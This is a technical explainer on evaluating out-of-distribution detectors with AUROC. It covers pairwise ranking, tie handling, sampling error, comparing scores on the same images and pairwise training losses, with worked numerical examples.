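# Measuring Out-of-Distribution Detection with the Area Under the ROC Curve: Pairwise Ranking and the Choice of Uncertainty Score

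## Out-of-distribution inputs, detector scores and the ROC curve

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs to a deployed model that come from a different source than its training data. It matters particularly for classifiers, because a classifier assigns every input to one of its classes, even if none of them applies. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) dates the name to 2017. A detector gives each input a numerical score, and researchers usually judge the detector by the area under its receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC).

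CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes of animals and vehicles. SVHN (Street View House Numbers) contains close-up photographs of the digits on house fronts. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a CIFAR-10 photograph of a frog that was absent from training is an in-distribution (ID) input, since it comes from the same distribution as the training data. An SVHN photograph of a 7 is an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, and none of the network's ten classes is right for it.

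ID and OOD describe where an input came from, not how odd it looks. A frog photographed in bad light from a strange angle may be very rare within CIFAR-10, but it is still ID. For this reason, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) distinguish OOD detection from outlier detection in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) give a formal definition in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a large benchmark of detectors. Roughly, one distribution is OOD relative to another if nearly all of its probability lies in a region where the other has almost none. Nobody can check this condition directly for real photographs, so benchmarks use a second dataset whose classes do not overlap with those of the first.

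### New classes, changed styles, near and far

House numbers differ from CIFAR-10 photographs in two ways: they belong to none of the ten classes, and they look different, with tight crops and flat backgrounds. Semantic shift means that new classes appear, while covariate shift changes how images look but not their classes, as with blur, a new camera or a cartoon style. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats the two as separate axes and gives the examples of a vision system that encounters a bicycle for the first time (semantic) and one that must work at night (covariate).

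Researchers disagree about whether the night-time picture should count as OOD. Yang and colleagues treat semantic shift as the main target, because people normally want a classifier to cope with a change of style. They allow exceptions such as medical imaging, where a cautious model should reject anything unlike its training data. Zhang and colleagues count a blurry dog as ID, since the right answer is still "dog". *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) describes earlier work that labelled every covariate-shifted image OOD. It also describes failure detection, which counts such an image as ID only if the model classifies it correctly. The same detector, if it flags blurry dogs, scores higher when they are labelled OOD than when they are labelled ID.

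OOD test sets also differ in how closely they resemble the ID data. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, SVHN is far OOD. CIFAR-100, which has a hundred other classes, is near OOD because both CIFAR datasets are subsets of the same larger image set and differ little except in their classes. Near OOD inputs are usually harder to detect. The difference between near and far is a matter of degree. *Exploring Covariate and Concept Shift for Detection and Calibration of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2021) divides CIFAR-100 into ten groups at increasing distance from the CIFAR-10 classes, measured by the similarity of the class names in a word-embedding space, and finds that the difficulty of detection follows that ordering.

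OOD sets are sometimes labeled near or far by difficulty rather than content. ImageNet, the standard large image collection, has 1,000 classes in its usual benchmark version, and Zhang and colleagues found no clear way to say which other classes are close to these. They instead sorted the OOD sets by how well existing detectors did on them, so near OOD scores are lower on that benchmark because of how the sets were sorted.

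### From logits to a decision

The last layer of the CIFAR-10 network produces ten raw numbers, one per class, known as logits. They can take any value. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each and dividing by the total:

p(class k) = exp(zₖ) / [exp(z₁) + … + exp(z₁₀)],

where zₖ is the logit for class k. Suppose a house number produces a logit of 5 for "truck" and 0 for each of the other nine classes. Since exp(5) is about 148.4, "truck" receives 148.4/157.4, or 94%, and the others about 0.6% each. Two features of the formula matter for detection. The ten probabilities always sum to one, with nothing set aside for "none of these". And only the differences between logits count: adding 3 to all ten would leave every probability where it was.

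A score is any number that a detector computes from an input, usually using the trained network. One simple choice is one minus the largest softmax probability, which gives 0.06 for the house number above. Other scores use the logits directly, the activations of earlier layers, or several networks. A score need not be a probability or stay within fixed bounds (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026, *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*). To turn a score into a decision, the user picks a threshold λ and flags an input x as OOD if its score s(x) is at least λ.

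This rule can go wrong in two ways. It can flag an ordinary frog, or it can let a house number through. Raising the threshold spares more frogs and misses more house numbers. Two rates keep track of the trade, and Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, define them in the form that suits this task:

- The true-positive rate is the share of OOD inputs that the detector flags.
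- The false-positive rate is the share of ID inputs that the detector flags.

Each rate has its own denominator, so neither depends on how many OOD inputs there are for every ID input.

### Building the curve

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold varies. The name comes from radar engineers in the Second World War, who had to distinguish enemy objects from noise.

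Nine images are enough to draw an ROC curve by hand. In this example, four house numbers have scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and five held-out CIFAR-10 photographs have scores of 0.7, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With the threshold above 0.9, the detector flags nothing, so the true positive and false positive rates are both zero. Lowering the threshold past one image at a time then traces the rest of the curve.

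| Threshold | Newly flagged image | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 0.9 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | house number | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.8 | house number | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.7 | ID photograph | 0.50 | 0.2 |
| 0.6 | house number | 0.75 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | ID photograph | 0.75 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | house number | 1 | 0.4 |
| 0.3 | ID photograph | 1 | 0.6 |
| 0.2 | ID photograph | 1 | 0.8 |
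| 0.1 | ID photograph | 1 | 1 |

The ROC curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate, with the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis. Each flagged house number moves the curve up by a quarter, and each flagged ID photograph moves it right by a fifth, so the curve is a staircase from the bottom left to the top right. If a house number and a photograph had the same score, one step of the threshold would flag both, and the curve would rise diagonally there.

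The AUROC is the area under this staircase. The staircase has five columns, each 0.2 wide, with heights 0.5, 0.75, 1, 1 and 1, so the area is 0.85. The curve for a detector that gave every house number a higher score than every photograph would go straight up and then straight across, for an area of 1. If the scores carried no information about an image's source, the curve would on average follow the diagonal, for an area of 0.5. The area also equals the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random ID input, with ties counting one half.

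### Which way the score points

From here on, a higher score means an input is more likely to be OOD, and OOD is the positive class. Zhang and colleagues use the same convention, but many papers do not. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016), which set the pattern for later experiments, reports results with each class in turn as the positive one. Li and colleagues use the largest softmax probability as the score, so high values mean ID. Yang and colleagues treat normal inputs as positive when they explain how to evaluate anomaly detectors.

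For AUROC the difference is harmless if one changes the sign of the scores and also swaps the positive and negative classes, which Hendrycks and Gimpel note leaves the area unchanged. Changing only one of the two turns an area of A into 1 − A, so the 0.85 above would become 0.15. A published AUROC far below 0.5 is therefore a reason to check the sign first, though a score can also really rank inputs the wrong way. In the results of Zhang and colleagues, for example, a method called RankFeat reaches only 38% on the far OOD sets for a 200-class version of ImageNet.

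### Several predictions for one input

Some scores need more than one prediction for the same image, because they measure how far several plausible networks disagree. There are three common ways to get these predictions:

- **Deep ensemble.** Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, train several networks, five by default, on the same data. The networks differ only in their random starting weights and in the order in which they see the examples.
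- **Monte Carlo dropout.** Dropout is a training technique that switches off randomly chosen units of a network. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, leave it on after training and run the same image through the network many times, with different units off on each pass.
- **Samples from an approximate posterior.** Bayesian methods replace the single set of trained weights with a probability distribution over weights given the data, the posterior. Nobody can compute it exactly for a neural network of realistic size, so these methods fit an approximation, draw several sets of weights from it and make a prediction with each.

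In all three cases, a house-number image gets several lists of ten probabilities. Averaging the lists gives a combined prediction, and the spread among them provides information that a single run of one network cannot. Producing several lists takes more computation. A five-member ensemble requires five training runs and five evaluations of every image, whereas dropout requires one training run but still many evaluations.

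Interest in that spread comes from a distinction between two kinds of uncertainty, which Paplhám and colleagues trace to risk analysis and reliability engineering. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data, and epistemic uncertainty from a lack of knowledge that more data could remove. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, compare a coin flip with the question of whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili may give even odds on both, but a dictionary would settle the meaning of the word.

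A CIFAR-10 photograph so blurred that people cannot agree whether it shows a cat or a dog carries aleatoric uncertainty, which more pictures of cats and dogs would not resolve. The uncertainty about the house number is different because the training data did not cover digits. The boundary between reducible and irreducible uncertainty depends on what one holds fixed. Hüllermeier and Waegeman show two classes that overlap when the data record one feature but separate when a second is added. Similarly, a sharper camera might show whether the animal is a cat or a dog. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) makes the general point that what counts as reducible depends heavily on what one defines as knowledge.

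If epistemic uncertainty reflects a model's ignorance, a model whose training images include frogs should be more uncertain about house numbers than about held-out frogs. People therefore use OOD detection to test uncertainty estimates as well as to catch unusual inputs. According to *probly* (2026), a paper on a software library of uncertainty methods, OOD detection is most commonly used as a proxy for the quality of epistemic uncertainty. Paplhám and colleagues dispute that use.

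### The standard experiment

The usual experiment has changed little since Hendrycks and Gimpel. Researchers train a classifier on ID data only, compute the score for every image in a held-out ID test set and a separate OOD set, and report the AUROC. For example, in their CIFAR-10 experiment, Zhang and colleagues train a ResNet-18, a mid-sized image network, on the 50,000 training photographs. They keep 1,000 of the 10,000 test photographs for tuning and use the other 9,000 as the ID test set. The near OOD sets are CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and the far ones are SVHN, MNIST (handwritten digits), Textures and Places365 (scenes). They compute an AUROC for each set, average within the near and far groups, and repeat the procedure over three training runs. They also report the network's accuracy on ID images, because a detector that made the classifier much less accurate would be of little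 use.

Much of the work in building an OOD benchmark is keeping in-distribution images out of the OOD test sets. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from Places365 because their content overlapped with CIFAR-10. Some earlier studies had tuned their detectors on the same test images they reported results on, so the benchmark provides a separate OOD tuning set from 20 Tiny ImageNet classes that don't appear in the test. One family of methods trains on OOD images, which must come from different classes than the test images.

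The CIFAR-10 network reaches an average AUROC of 88.0% on the near sets and 90.7% on the far sets when the score is one minus the largest softmax probability. A network trained on CIFAR-100 does better on its near sets (CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet), averaging 80.3%, than on the same four far sets, where it averages 77.8%. Digits and textures look nothing like the CIFAR-100 photographs, but this score separates them from those photographs less well than it does pictures of other everyday objects.

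## AUROC as the share of correctly ordered pairs

The area under the staircase in the previous section is 0.85, which is also the share of correctly ordered pairs. Pairing each of the four house numbers (OOD) with each of the five photographs (ID) gives 20 pairs. The house number has the higher score in 17 of them, a share of 17/20.

The area and the count agree because each column of the staircase belongs to one photograph, and its height is the share of house numbers that score higher than that photograph. When the falling threshold reaches the photograph that scored 0.7, the detector has already flagged two of the four house numbers, so that column is 0.5 high. When it reaches the photograph that scored 0.5, the detector has flagged three, and the column is 0.75 high. The other three photographs score below every house number, so their columns have height 1. Since the columns are equally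 wide, the area is the average of these shares.

### From the area to a probability

The same argument applies to distributions of scores. Let X be the score of a random ID input and Y the score of a random OOD input, drawn independently. At a threshold λ, the false-positive rate is P(X ≥ λ) and the true-positive rate is P(Y ≥ λ). Assume for now that scores are continuous, so ties have probability zero, and let f be the probability density of X.

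1. Lowering the threshold by a tiny amount dλ moves the curve to the right by f(λ)dλ, the share of ID inputs whose scores lie in that gap.
2. The curve's height there is P(Y ≥ λ), so the move adds a strip of area P(Y ≥ λ) f(λ)dλ.
3. Adding up the strips gives AUROC = ∫ P(Y ≥ λ) f(λ) dλ.
4. This integral is the average of P(Y ≥ λ) when λ is itself a random ID score. Because X and Y are independent, the average is P(Y ≥ X), which equals P(Y > X) when there are no ties.

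Now suppose that some ID and some OOD inputs share a score t. When the threshold passes t, the curve moves right by P(X = t) and up by P(Y = t) in a single step, and a straight line joins the two points. The area under that line is its width times its average height, P(X = t) × [P(Y > t) + ½P(Y = t)]. Summing over all such values gives the general formula:

AUROC = P(Y > X) + ½ P(Y = X).

The half comes from the straight line. It is also what one would get by tossing a coin whenever two scores are equal.

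The psychologists Green and Swets showed that the area under the ROC curve is the probability of a correct choice in a two-alternative forced choice experiment, where a person gets two stimuli, one of pure noise and one with a signal in the noise, and must pick out the signal. *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic* (Hanley and McNeil, 1982) applied this result to radiology, where a reader usually rates scans one at a time. Computing the area from these ratings is equivalent to pairing each diseased scan with each healthy one and finding how often the diseased scan has the higher rating. An OOD detector also scores images one at a time. Given pairs of one in-distribution image and one house number, its AUROC is how often choosing the higher-scoring image would pick out the house number. The proof needs no assumption about the shape of either distribution.

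### Counting pairs and adding ranks

With m ID scores and n OOD scores, the estimate of the AUROC is the share of the mn ID-OOD pairs that are correctly ordered. This share is U/(mn), where U is the number of pairs in which the OOD score is higher, plus half the number of ties. U is the Mann–Whitney statistic, from a 1940s test of whether one group tends to have larger values than another.

In this example, the ID scores are 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7, and the OOD scores are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9. The table shows the credit for each ID-OOD pair.

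| | ID 0.1 | ID 0.2 | ID 0.4 | ID 0.7 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OOD 0.4 | 1 | 1 | ½ | 0 | 2.5 |
| OOD 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| OOD 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The credits add up to U = 9.5 out of 12, so the AUROC is 0.79.

Listing pairs becomes slow for large test sets, since the work grows with the square of the number of inputs, as *Maintaining AUC and H-measure over time* (2021) points out. With 9,000 ID and 10,000 OOD images there are 90 million pairs. Ranks avoid the list:

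1. Sort all m + n scores together and number them from 1 for the lowest.
2. Give tied scores the average of the positions they occupy.
3. Add up the ranks of the OOD inputs to get R.
4. Compute U = R − n(n + 1)/2 and divide by mn.

In the example, the sorted scores are 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. The two scores of 0.4 occupy positions 3 and 4, so each gets rank 3.5. The OOD ranks are 3.5, 5 and 7, which sum to 15.5. Subtracting 3 × 4/2 = 6 leaves 9.5, as before.

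An input's rank is the number of inputs at or below it in the sorted list. For an OOD input, this counts the ID inputs it outscores plus the OOD inputs up to and including itself. The subtraction removes the OOD count, leaving the number of correctly ordered pairs. Summed over all n OOD inputs, the OOD count is 1 + 2 + … + n, or n(n + 1)/2, whatever the scores are.

*Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) notes that the identity fails if every tied score gets the lowest position in its group instead of the average from step 2. In this example, that rule would give the OOD input at 0.4 a rank of 3, so U would be 9 and the AUROC would be 0.75. A program that breaks ties by the order of inputs in the file would give 0.75 or 0.83, depending on which dataset came first.

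Ties were common in Hanley and McNeil's data. In their main example, one reader rated 109 CT scans, 58 normal and 51 abnormal, on a five-step scale from "definitely normal" to "definitely abnormal". U is 2,642 out of 2,958 pairs, which gives an area of 0.893. Counting from their table of ratings, 310 of the pairs are ties. Giving ties no credit instead of half would have made the area 0.84, and giving them full credit would have made it 0.95. A smooth curve fitted to the same ratings had an area of 0.911. Hanley and McNeil attributed the difference to the coarse scale, which tends to lower the estimate.

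Rounding can create ties among neural network scores too, even though the scores look continuous. If the top logit leads the nine others by 20, the softmax confidence differs from 1 by about two parts in a hundred million. That difference is too small for 32-bit arithmetic to record, so every image with such a lead gets a confidence of exactly 1.

### Which changes to a score matter

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so applying a strictly increasing function to them does not change it. One minus the softmax confidence, the negative of the confidence, and the negative of its logarithm therefore all give the same AUROC. Compressing the scores from a range of 0 to 1 into a range of 0.50 to 0.51 also leaves AUROC unchanged, provided their order stays the same.

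Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, call two scores equivalent if their AUROCs agree for every possible choice of ID and OOD distributions. They prove that this happens exactly when one score is a strictly increasing function of the other. Equivalent scores also have the same false-positive rate at any given true-positive rate, although their thresholds may differ.

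For the converse, if neither score is an increasing function of the other, then one score ranks some input a above some input b, while the other ranks a below b or ties them. If the OOD distribution contains only a and the ID distribution contains only b, the first score has an AUROC of 1. The second has an AUROC of 0 if it reverses the order, or ½ if it ties them.

Wang and Xiao (2026), in *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use the same construction to show that any adjustment to a detector that breaks even one correct ordering lowers the AUROC for some pair of distributions. An adjustment that never lowers the AUROC must keep every ordering, so it cannot raise the AUROC either. Whether one score beats another therefore always depends on the ID and OOD data.

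OOD detection methods that look unrelated can order every pair of inputs the same way. One approach estimates the density of an input under the OOD distribution and divides it by the density under the ID distribution. This likelihood ratio, r, is the score with the highest possible AUROC. Another approach trains a binary classifier to tell ID from OOD images. If a share π of its training images is OOD, its ideal output is πr/(πr + 1 − π), which rises whenever r rises. Changing π changes the ideal classifier's probabilities but not the order of any pair.

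Conversely, two scores that look alike may rank images differently. Suppose a ten-class network also trains on OOD images. The designer can put those images into an eleventh class, or can train the network to give all ten classes equal probability on them. Let q be the probability that an input is ID, and c the largest class probability given that it is ID. Bitterwolf and colleagues show that, for an ideally trained network, the largest of the ten ordinary class probabilities is qc in the eleven-class design and qc + (1 − q)/10 in the equal-probability design. Take one image with q = 0.5 and c = 1, and another with q = 0.9 and c = 0.58. The eleven-class design gives them 0.50 and 0.52, so the first looks more OOD. The equal-probability design gives them 0.55 and 0.53, so the second looks more OOD. In their experiments, the methods still performed similarly when trained in the same way, so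 a mathematical difference in ranking may have little effect in practice.

### Values below one half

Negating the score turns an AUROC of A into 1 − A because it reverses the order of every pair except ties, which stay tied. Swapping the positive class as well restores the original AUROC.

Some fields report the Gini coefficient, 2 × AUROC − 1, which *Empirical AUC for evaluating probabilistic forecasts* (2015) describes as running from −1 to 1. The coefficient equals the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. In the example above, that is (9 − 2)/12, or 0.58. A negative Gini coefficient, like an AUROC below 0.5, means more pairs are in the wrong order than in the right order.

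A score can rank most pairs in the wrong order even when its sign is correct. *Can Molecular Foundation Models Know What They Don't Know?* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tests detectors on molecules instead of photographs. On an HIV dataset in which the ID and OOD molecules differ in size, softmax confidence has an AUROC of 0.194 because the classifier is usually more confident about the OOD molecules. Flipping the sign would give 0.806. But on another dataset, split by the molecules' core structure, the same score with the same features has an AUROC of 0.677, and flipping the sign would lower it to 0.323. Without OOD examples from the shift in question, one cannot know which sign to give the score.

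### Several OOD sets at once

Suppose a random OOD input is a house number with probability w and a texture otherwise. The chance that it scores higher than a random ID input is w times the chance for house numbers plus (1 − w) times the chance for textures. So the AUROC against a mixture is the average of the separate AUROCs, weighted by their shares of the mixture. This follows from the formula of Bitterwolf and colleagues, which is an expectation over pairs, and the same reasoning applies to a mixture of ID sets.

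The weights can change the reported AUROC. If a detector has an AUROC of 0.95 against 26,000 house numbers and 0.80 against 6,000 textures, pooling the images gives 0.92, while averaging the two results gives 0.875. Both are valid, but the pooled figure measures performance on an image drawn at random from the combined set, while the average treats the datasets as equally important whatever their size.

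The rule holds only for a single score compared with the same ID inputs. It does not cover pooling scores from different networks, because pooling adds unintended pairs. Suppose one network gives its ID image 0.1 and its OOD image 0.3, and another gives 0.5 and 0.7. Each network has an AUROC of 1. After pooling, the OOD image at 0.3 scores below the ID image at 0.5, and the AUROC is 0.75. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* warns similarly against pooling scores across classes. For repeated training runs, the safe procedure is to compute an AUROC for each run and average the results.

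### When the scores are Gaussian

If both sets of scores follow normal distributions, the AUROC has a closed form. Let ID scores have mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀, and OOD scores μ₁ and σ₁. The difference Y − X is then also normal, with mean μ₁ − μ₀ and variance σ₀² + σ₁². The AUROC is the probability that this difference is positive:

AUROC = Φ[(μ₁ − μ₀) / √(σ₀² + σ₁²)],

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable lies below z.

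When the two standard deviations are equal, the formula converts an AUROC into a distance between the means. An AUROC of 0.80 corresponds to a distance of 1.19 standard deviations, 0.90 to 1.81, 0.95 to 2.33, and 0.99 to 3.29. Going from 0.95 to 0.99 requires about the same increase in distance as going from 0.80 to 0.94, although the gain in AUROC is less than a third as large.

Real scores are rarely normally distributed. Softmax confidences, for instance, cluster near 1. Applying the same increasing function to all scores leaves the AUROC unchanged, so the formula still holds if one such function makes both distributions normal. This is a weaker requirement than the scores themselves being normal. Counting pairs requires neither condition, and with thousands of finely graded scores there is little reason to use another method.

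The formula also shows that a score can contain information that the AUROC does not reflect. If the ID and OOD scores have equal means, the AUROC is 0.5, even if the OOD scores are five times as spread out. A rule that flagged both very high and very low scores would catch many of those OOD inputs, but a single threshold can only flag scores on one side of it.

### Sampling error

A different test sample would give a different AUROC. The pairs share inputs, so they are not independent trials. The example has 12 pairs but only seven inputs. If the OOD input at 0.4 had scored 0.05 instead, every entry in its row of the table would have been zero.

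To find the variance of the estimate, consider what one pair has in common with the others. Let A be the true AUROC and suppose there are no ties. A single pair is right with probability A, so its own variance is A(1 − A). It shares its ID input with n − 1 other pairs and its OOD input with m − 1 others, and is independent of the rest. Two quantities describe the sharing. Q₁ is the probability that two random OOD inputs both outscore one random ID input, and Q₂ is the probability that one random OOD input outscores two random ID inputs. Adding up the variances and covariances gives the formula that Hanley and McNeil use for the standard error (SE):

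SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (m − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (mn).

Q₁ and Q₂ can be estimated by counting if the scores are available. Otherwise, a published AUROC is enough to use the approximations Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A), which are exact for a particular pair of exponential distributions. Hanley and McNeil compared these with results for several Gaussian and gamma distributions and found that the shape of the distribution made little difference. For their CT scans, counting gave a standard error of 3.2 percentage points, and the approximation gave 3.07. For data with ties, *Confidence intervals for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve* (2018) gives a version of the formula that subtracts a quarter of the probability of a tie from the A(1 − A) term.

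At an AUROC of 0.80 with 25 ID and 50 OOD images, Q₁ is 0.667 and Q₂ is 0.711. The numerator is 0.16 + 49 × 0.0267 + 24 × 0.0711, or about 3.17. Dividing by the 1,250 pairs and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.050. The table repeats the calculation for other test sets. Its last column shows the standard error that results from wrongly treating the pairs as independent.

| ID images | OOD images | SE at AUROC 0.80 | SE at AUROC 0.95 | SE at 0.80 if pairs were independent |
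|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 50 | 0.050 | 0.024 | 0.011 |
| 84 | 20 | 0.063 | 0.035 | 0.010 |
| 300 | 300 | 0.018 | 0.009 | 0.0013 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.00004 |

With 25 images of one kind and 50 of the other, a rough 95% interval around an AUROC of 0.80 runs from 0.70 to 0.90. Most published differences between detectors would fit inside that interval. Adding images of only one kind soon stops reducing the error much. With 50 OOD images and 10,000 ID images, the standard error is still 0.038.

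Reusing images in many pairs is worthwhile even though the pairs are not independent. Hanley and McNeil calculate that an experiment that used each image in only one pair would need about 200 images to reach a standard error of 0.03 at an AUROC of 0.9. With 109 images, their reader reached roughly the same standard error.

Test sets this small still appear. In *Better than Average*, Guarino, Winklmayr and colleagues (2026) compare ways of reducing a network's pixel-by-pixel uncertainties to one score, using networks that label every pixel of an image. Five of their ten OOD comparisons have only 25 or 26 ID images, and another has 84 ID and 20 OOD images. To estimate sampling error, they draw 500 bootstrap samples for each comparison, resampling the test images with replacement and recomputing the AUROC each time. They report larger spreads where there are fewer images.

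The significance tests are harder to accept. Guarino and colleagues apply a signed-rank test to the bootstrapped results across the ten datasets. If each dataset counts as one observation, the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 1/1,024. Yet many of the p-values they report for a related task, using the same procedure, approach machine precision, about 10⁻¹⁶ in standard 64-bit arithmetic. Values that small can only come from treating resamples as independent observations, and drawing 5,000 resamples instead of 500 would make them smaller still without adding any images.

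Confidence intervals are also less reliable in small samples. When the true AUROC is close to 1, the distribution of the estimate is skewed towards 0.5, and a symmetric interval can extend above 1. For an AUROC of 0.98 with samples of 25 and 50 images, the interval is 0.95 to 1.01. *Estimating discriminatory power and PD curves* (2009), a study of credit scores with few defaulters, reports that intervals based on the normal approximation work reasonably well with ten cases in the rarer class but not necessarily with five. It finds that bootstrap intervals are too narrow with 20 or fewer such cases.

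Testing whether a score has any value at all requires a separate calculation. If ID and OOD scores come from the same distribution, the estimated AUROC has mean 0.5 and variance (m + n + 1)/(12mn), a formula that *Using permutations to detect, quantify and correct for confounding* (2018) gives for data without ties. For 25 and 50 images the standard deviation is 0.071, so a useless score will often produce an AUROC anywhere from 0.36 to 0.64. But identical distributions are a stronger assumption than an AUROC of 0.5, as *Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney Test of No Group Discrimination* (2025) points out, and the variance can differ when only the weaker assumption holds. For example, if all 50 OOD scores cluster tightly at the median of the ID distribution, the estimate is the share of the 25 ID images that score below the cluster, and its standard deviation is 0.10.

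All these figures describe one fixed network. Retraining it from different random starting weights changes the scores, and adding more test images does not remove that variation. A standard error of 0.003 from 10,000 images of each kind can therefore make a comparison between two training methods look more certain than it is.

### Comparing two scores on the same images

Researchers usually want to know whether one score has a higher AUROC than another. If each score were tested on different images, the comparison would require many images. Hanley and McNeil calculate that a one-sided test at the 5% level needs 176 positive and 176 negative cases per score to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between AUROCs of 0.825 and 0.90.

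OOD experiments normally run both scores on the same images. An unusually hard house number tends to lower both AUROCs, so much of the error cancels in the difference between them. *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983) corrects for the correlation between the two AUROCs using a table that assumes Gaussian distributions. DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson (1988), in *Comparing the areas under two or more correlated receiver operating characteristic curves*, correct for it without that assumption.

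DeLong's method first computes the share of correctly ordered pairs for each input. *Sampling variability of nonparametric estimates* (1997) calls these shares placements. In the example, the OOD inputs have shares of 2.5/4, 3/4 and 4/4, which are the row totals of the table divided by four. The ID inputs have column shares of 1, 1, 0.83 and 0.33. Both lists average 0.79. The squared standard error is the sample variance of the OOD shares divided by n, plus the sample variance of the ID shares divided by m. This is 0.012 + 0.025 = 0.037, so the standard error is 0.19. The Hanley–McNeil approximation also gives 0.19.

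To compare two scores, one subtracts each input's share under one score from its share under the other, then applies the same calculation to the differences. Suppose a second score is identical except that it gives 0.5 to the OOD input that had 0.4. This breaks the tie, raising U to 10 and the AUROC to 0.83. Only one OOD input and one ID input have a nonzero difference. The standard error of the improvement is 0.06, whereas treating the two AUROCs as independent would have given 0.27. The improvement is only 0.04, so even with the smaller standard error, these seven inputs provide no good evidence for it.

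### Training on pairs

Wang and Xiao prove that, without ties, modifying a detector changes its AUROC by the share of pairs that go from wrong to right minus the share that go from right to wrong. They apply this result to a method that nudges each image's features towards the regions where the training classes lie and scores the image by how close it comes. Every image then looks at least as much like ID data as before, but the OOD images may gain more than the ID images do. One version of the method raised the AUROC on held-out validation data but lowered it on the benchmarks they transferred it to.

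They also show that a very small change in the score can affect the AUROC only by reordering pairs whose scores are nearly equal. If an image of a house number scores far above an image of a frog, it will still score higher after the change. This suggests training a detector on pairs and concentrating on those with close scores.

The count cannot serve as a training objective directly, because it moves in jumps. A slight change in the network's weights usually reorders no pair at all, so the gradient is zero and gives the training algorithm no direction. The usual remedy is a smooth substitute. In Mole-PAIR, the method of He and colleagues for molecules, the loss for an OOD score y and an ID score x is

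−log σ(β(y − x)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ),

and β sets how sharply the loss responds to the gap. The push on a pair is proportional to σ(−β(y − x)). When β(y − x) is −2, meaning that the pair is clearly in the wrong order, this weight is 0.88. For a tie it is 0.5, and for a pair that is in the right order by a margin of 4, it is 0.02. Training effort therefore goes mostly to pairs that are wrong or close.

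Mole-PAIR, a method from He and colleagues, leaves a large pretrained molecular network unchanged and trains only a small scoring network on top of it. On the EC50 dataset, with features from a pretrained network called MiniMol, it raises the AUROC from 0.685 for the best standard detector to 0.970 when the OOD molecules have new core structures, and from 0.572 to 0.711 when they come from different laboratory assays. On the ZINC dataset, split by core structure, Mole-PAIR does worse than the best standard detector, with an AUROC of 0.614 against 0.638 using MiniMol and 0.549 against 0.645 using a second pretrained network.

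These comparisons favour Mole-PAIR because it trains on OOD molecules from the kind of shift it will face in the test, and the standard detectors do not. Much of the gain may come from that extra information. He and colleagues attribute it to the pairwise loss. Their evidence is one task on which a pairwise loss separates ID from OOD scores, while two losses that treat each molecule separately leave the scores heavily overlapping. In the ideal case, though, the choice of loss should not matter. He and colleagues prove that the perfect minimiser of their loss orders inputs by the probability of being ID, and Bitterwolf and colleagues show that an ordinary binary classifier trained with cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, learns the same probability. Any advantage of the pairwise loss must therefore come from limited data, limited networks or the path that training takes.

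Experiments outside OOD detection suggest that the advantage is unreliable. *Pairwise AUC Optimization Needs Corrective Power* (2026) compares cross-entropy with several pairwise losses by AUROC on held-out data, using four networks on two-class image and text tasks. It also tests a warm start, in which a network trains with cross-entropy before switching to a pairwise loss. Some pairwise losses beat cross-entropy when used from the start of training, but others scored below it, even though they were designed to improve AUROC.

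## What AUROC leaves out, and how test sets change it

A deployed detector uses one fixed threshold, but AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that nobody would use. A detector with a higher AUROC can therefore be the worse choice at the false-alarm rate its users can accept.

### Curves that cross

Suppose detector A scores one tenth of the ID images above every OOD image and the other nine tenths below every OOD image. It orders 90% of pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 0.90. Detector B scores 60% of the OOD images above every ID image, but its scores for the other 40% have the same distribution as its scores for ID images, so it orders half of the pairs containing those OOD images correctly. Its AUROC is 0.6 + 0.4 × ½ = 0.80.

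If users can tolerate false alarms on only 1% of ID images, detector A is useless because the threshold they need lets every OOD image through. Detector B still catches 60% of them. The two ROC curves cross at a false-positive rate of 10%. Above that rate, A catches every OOD image, while B misses about a third.

| Measure | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| OOD images caught at a 1% false-positive rate | 0% | 60% |
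| FPR95, OOD positive | 10% | 87.5% |
| FPR95, ID positive | 100% | 38% |
| Partial AUROC up to a 10% false-positive rate, rescaled | 0 | 0.62 |

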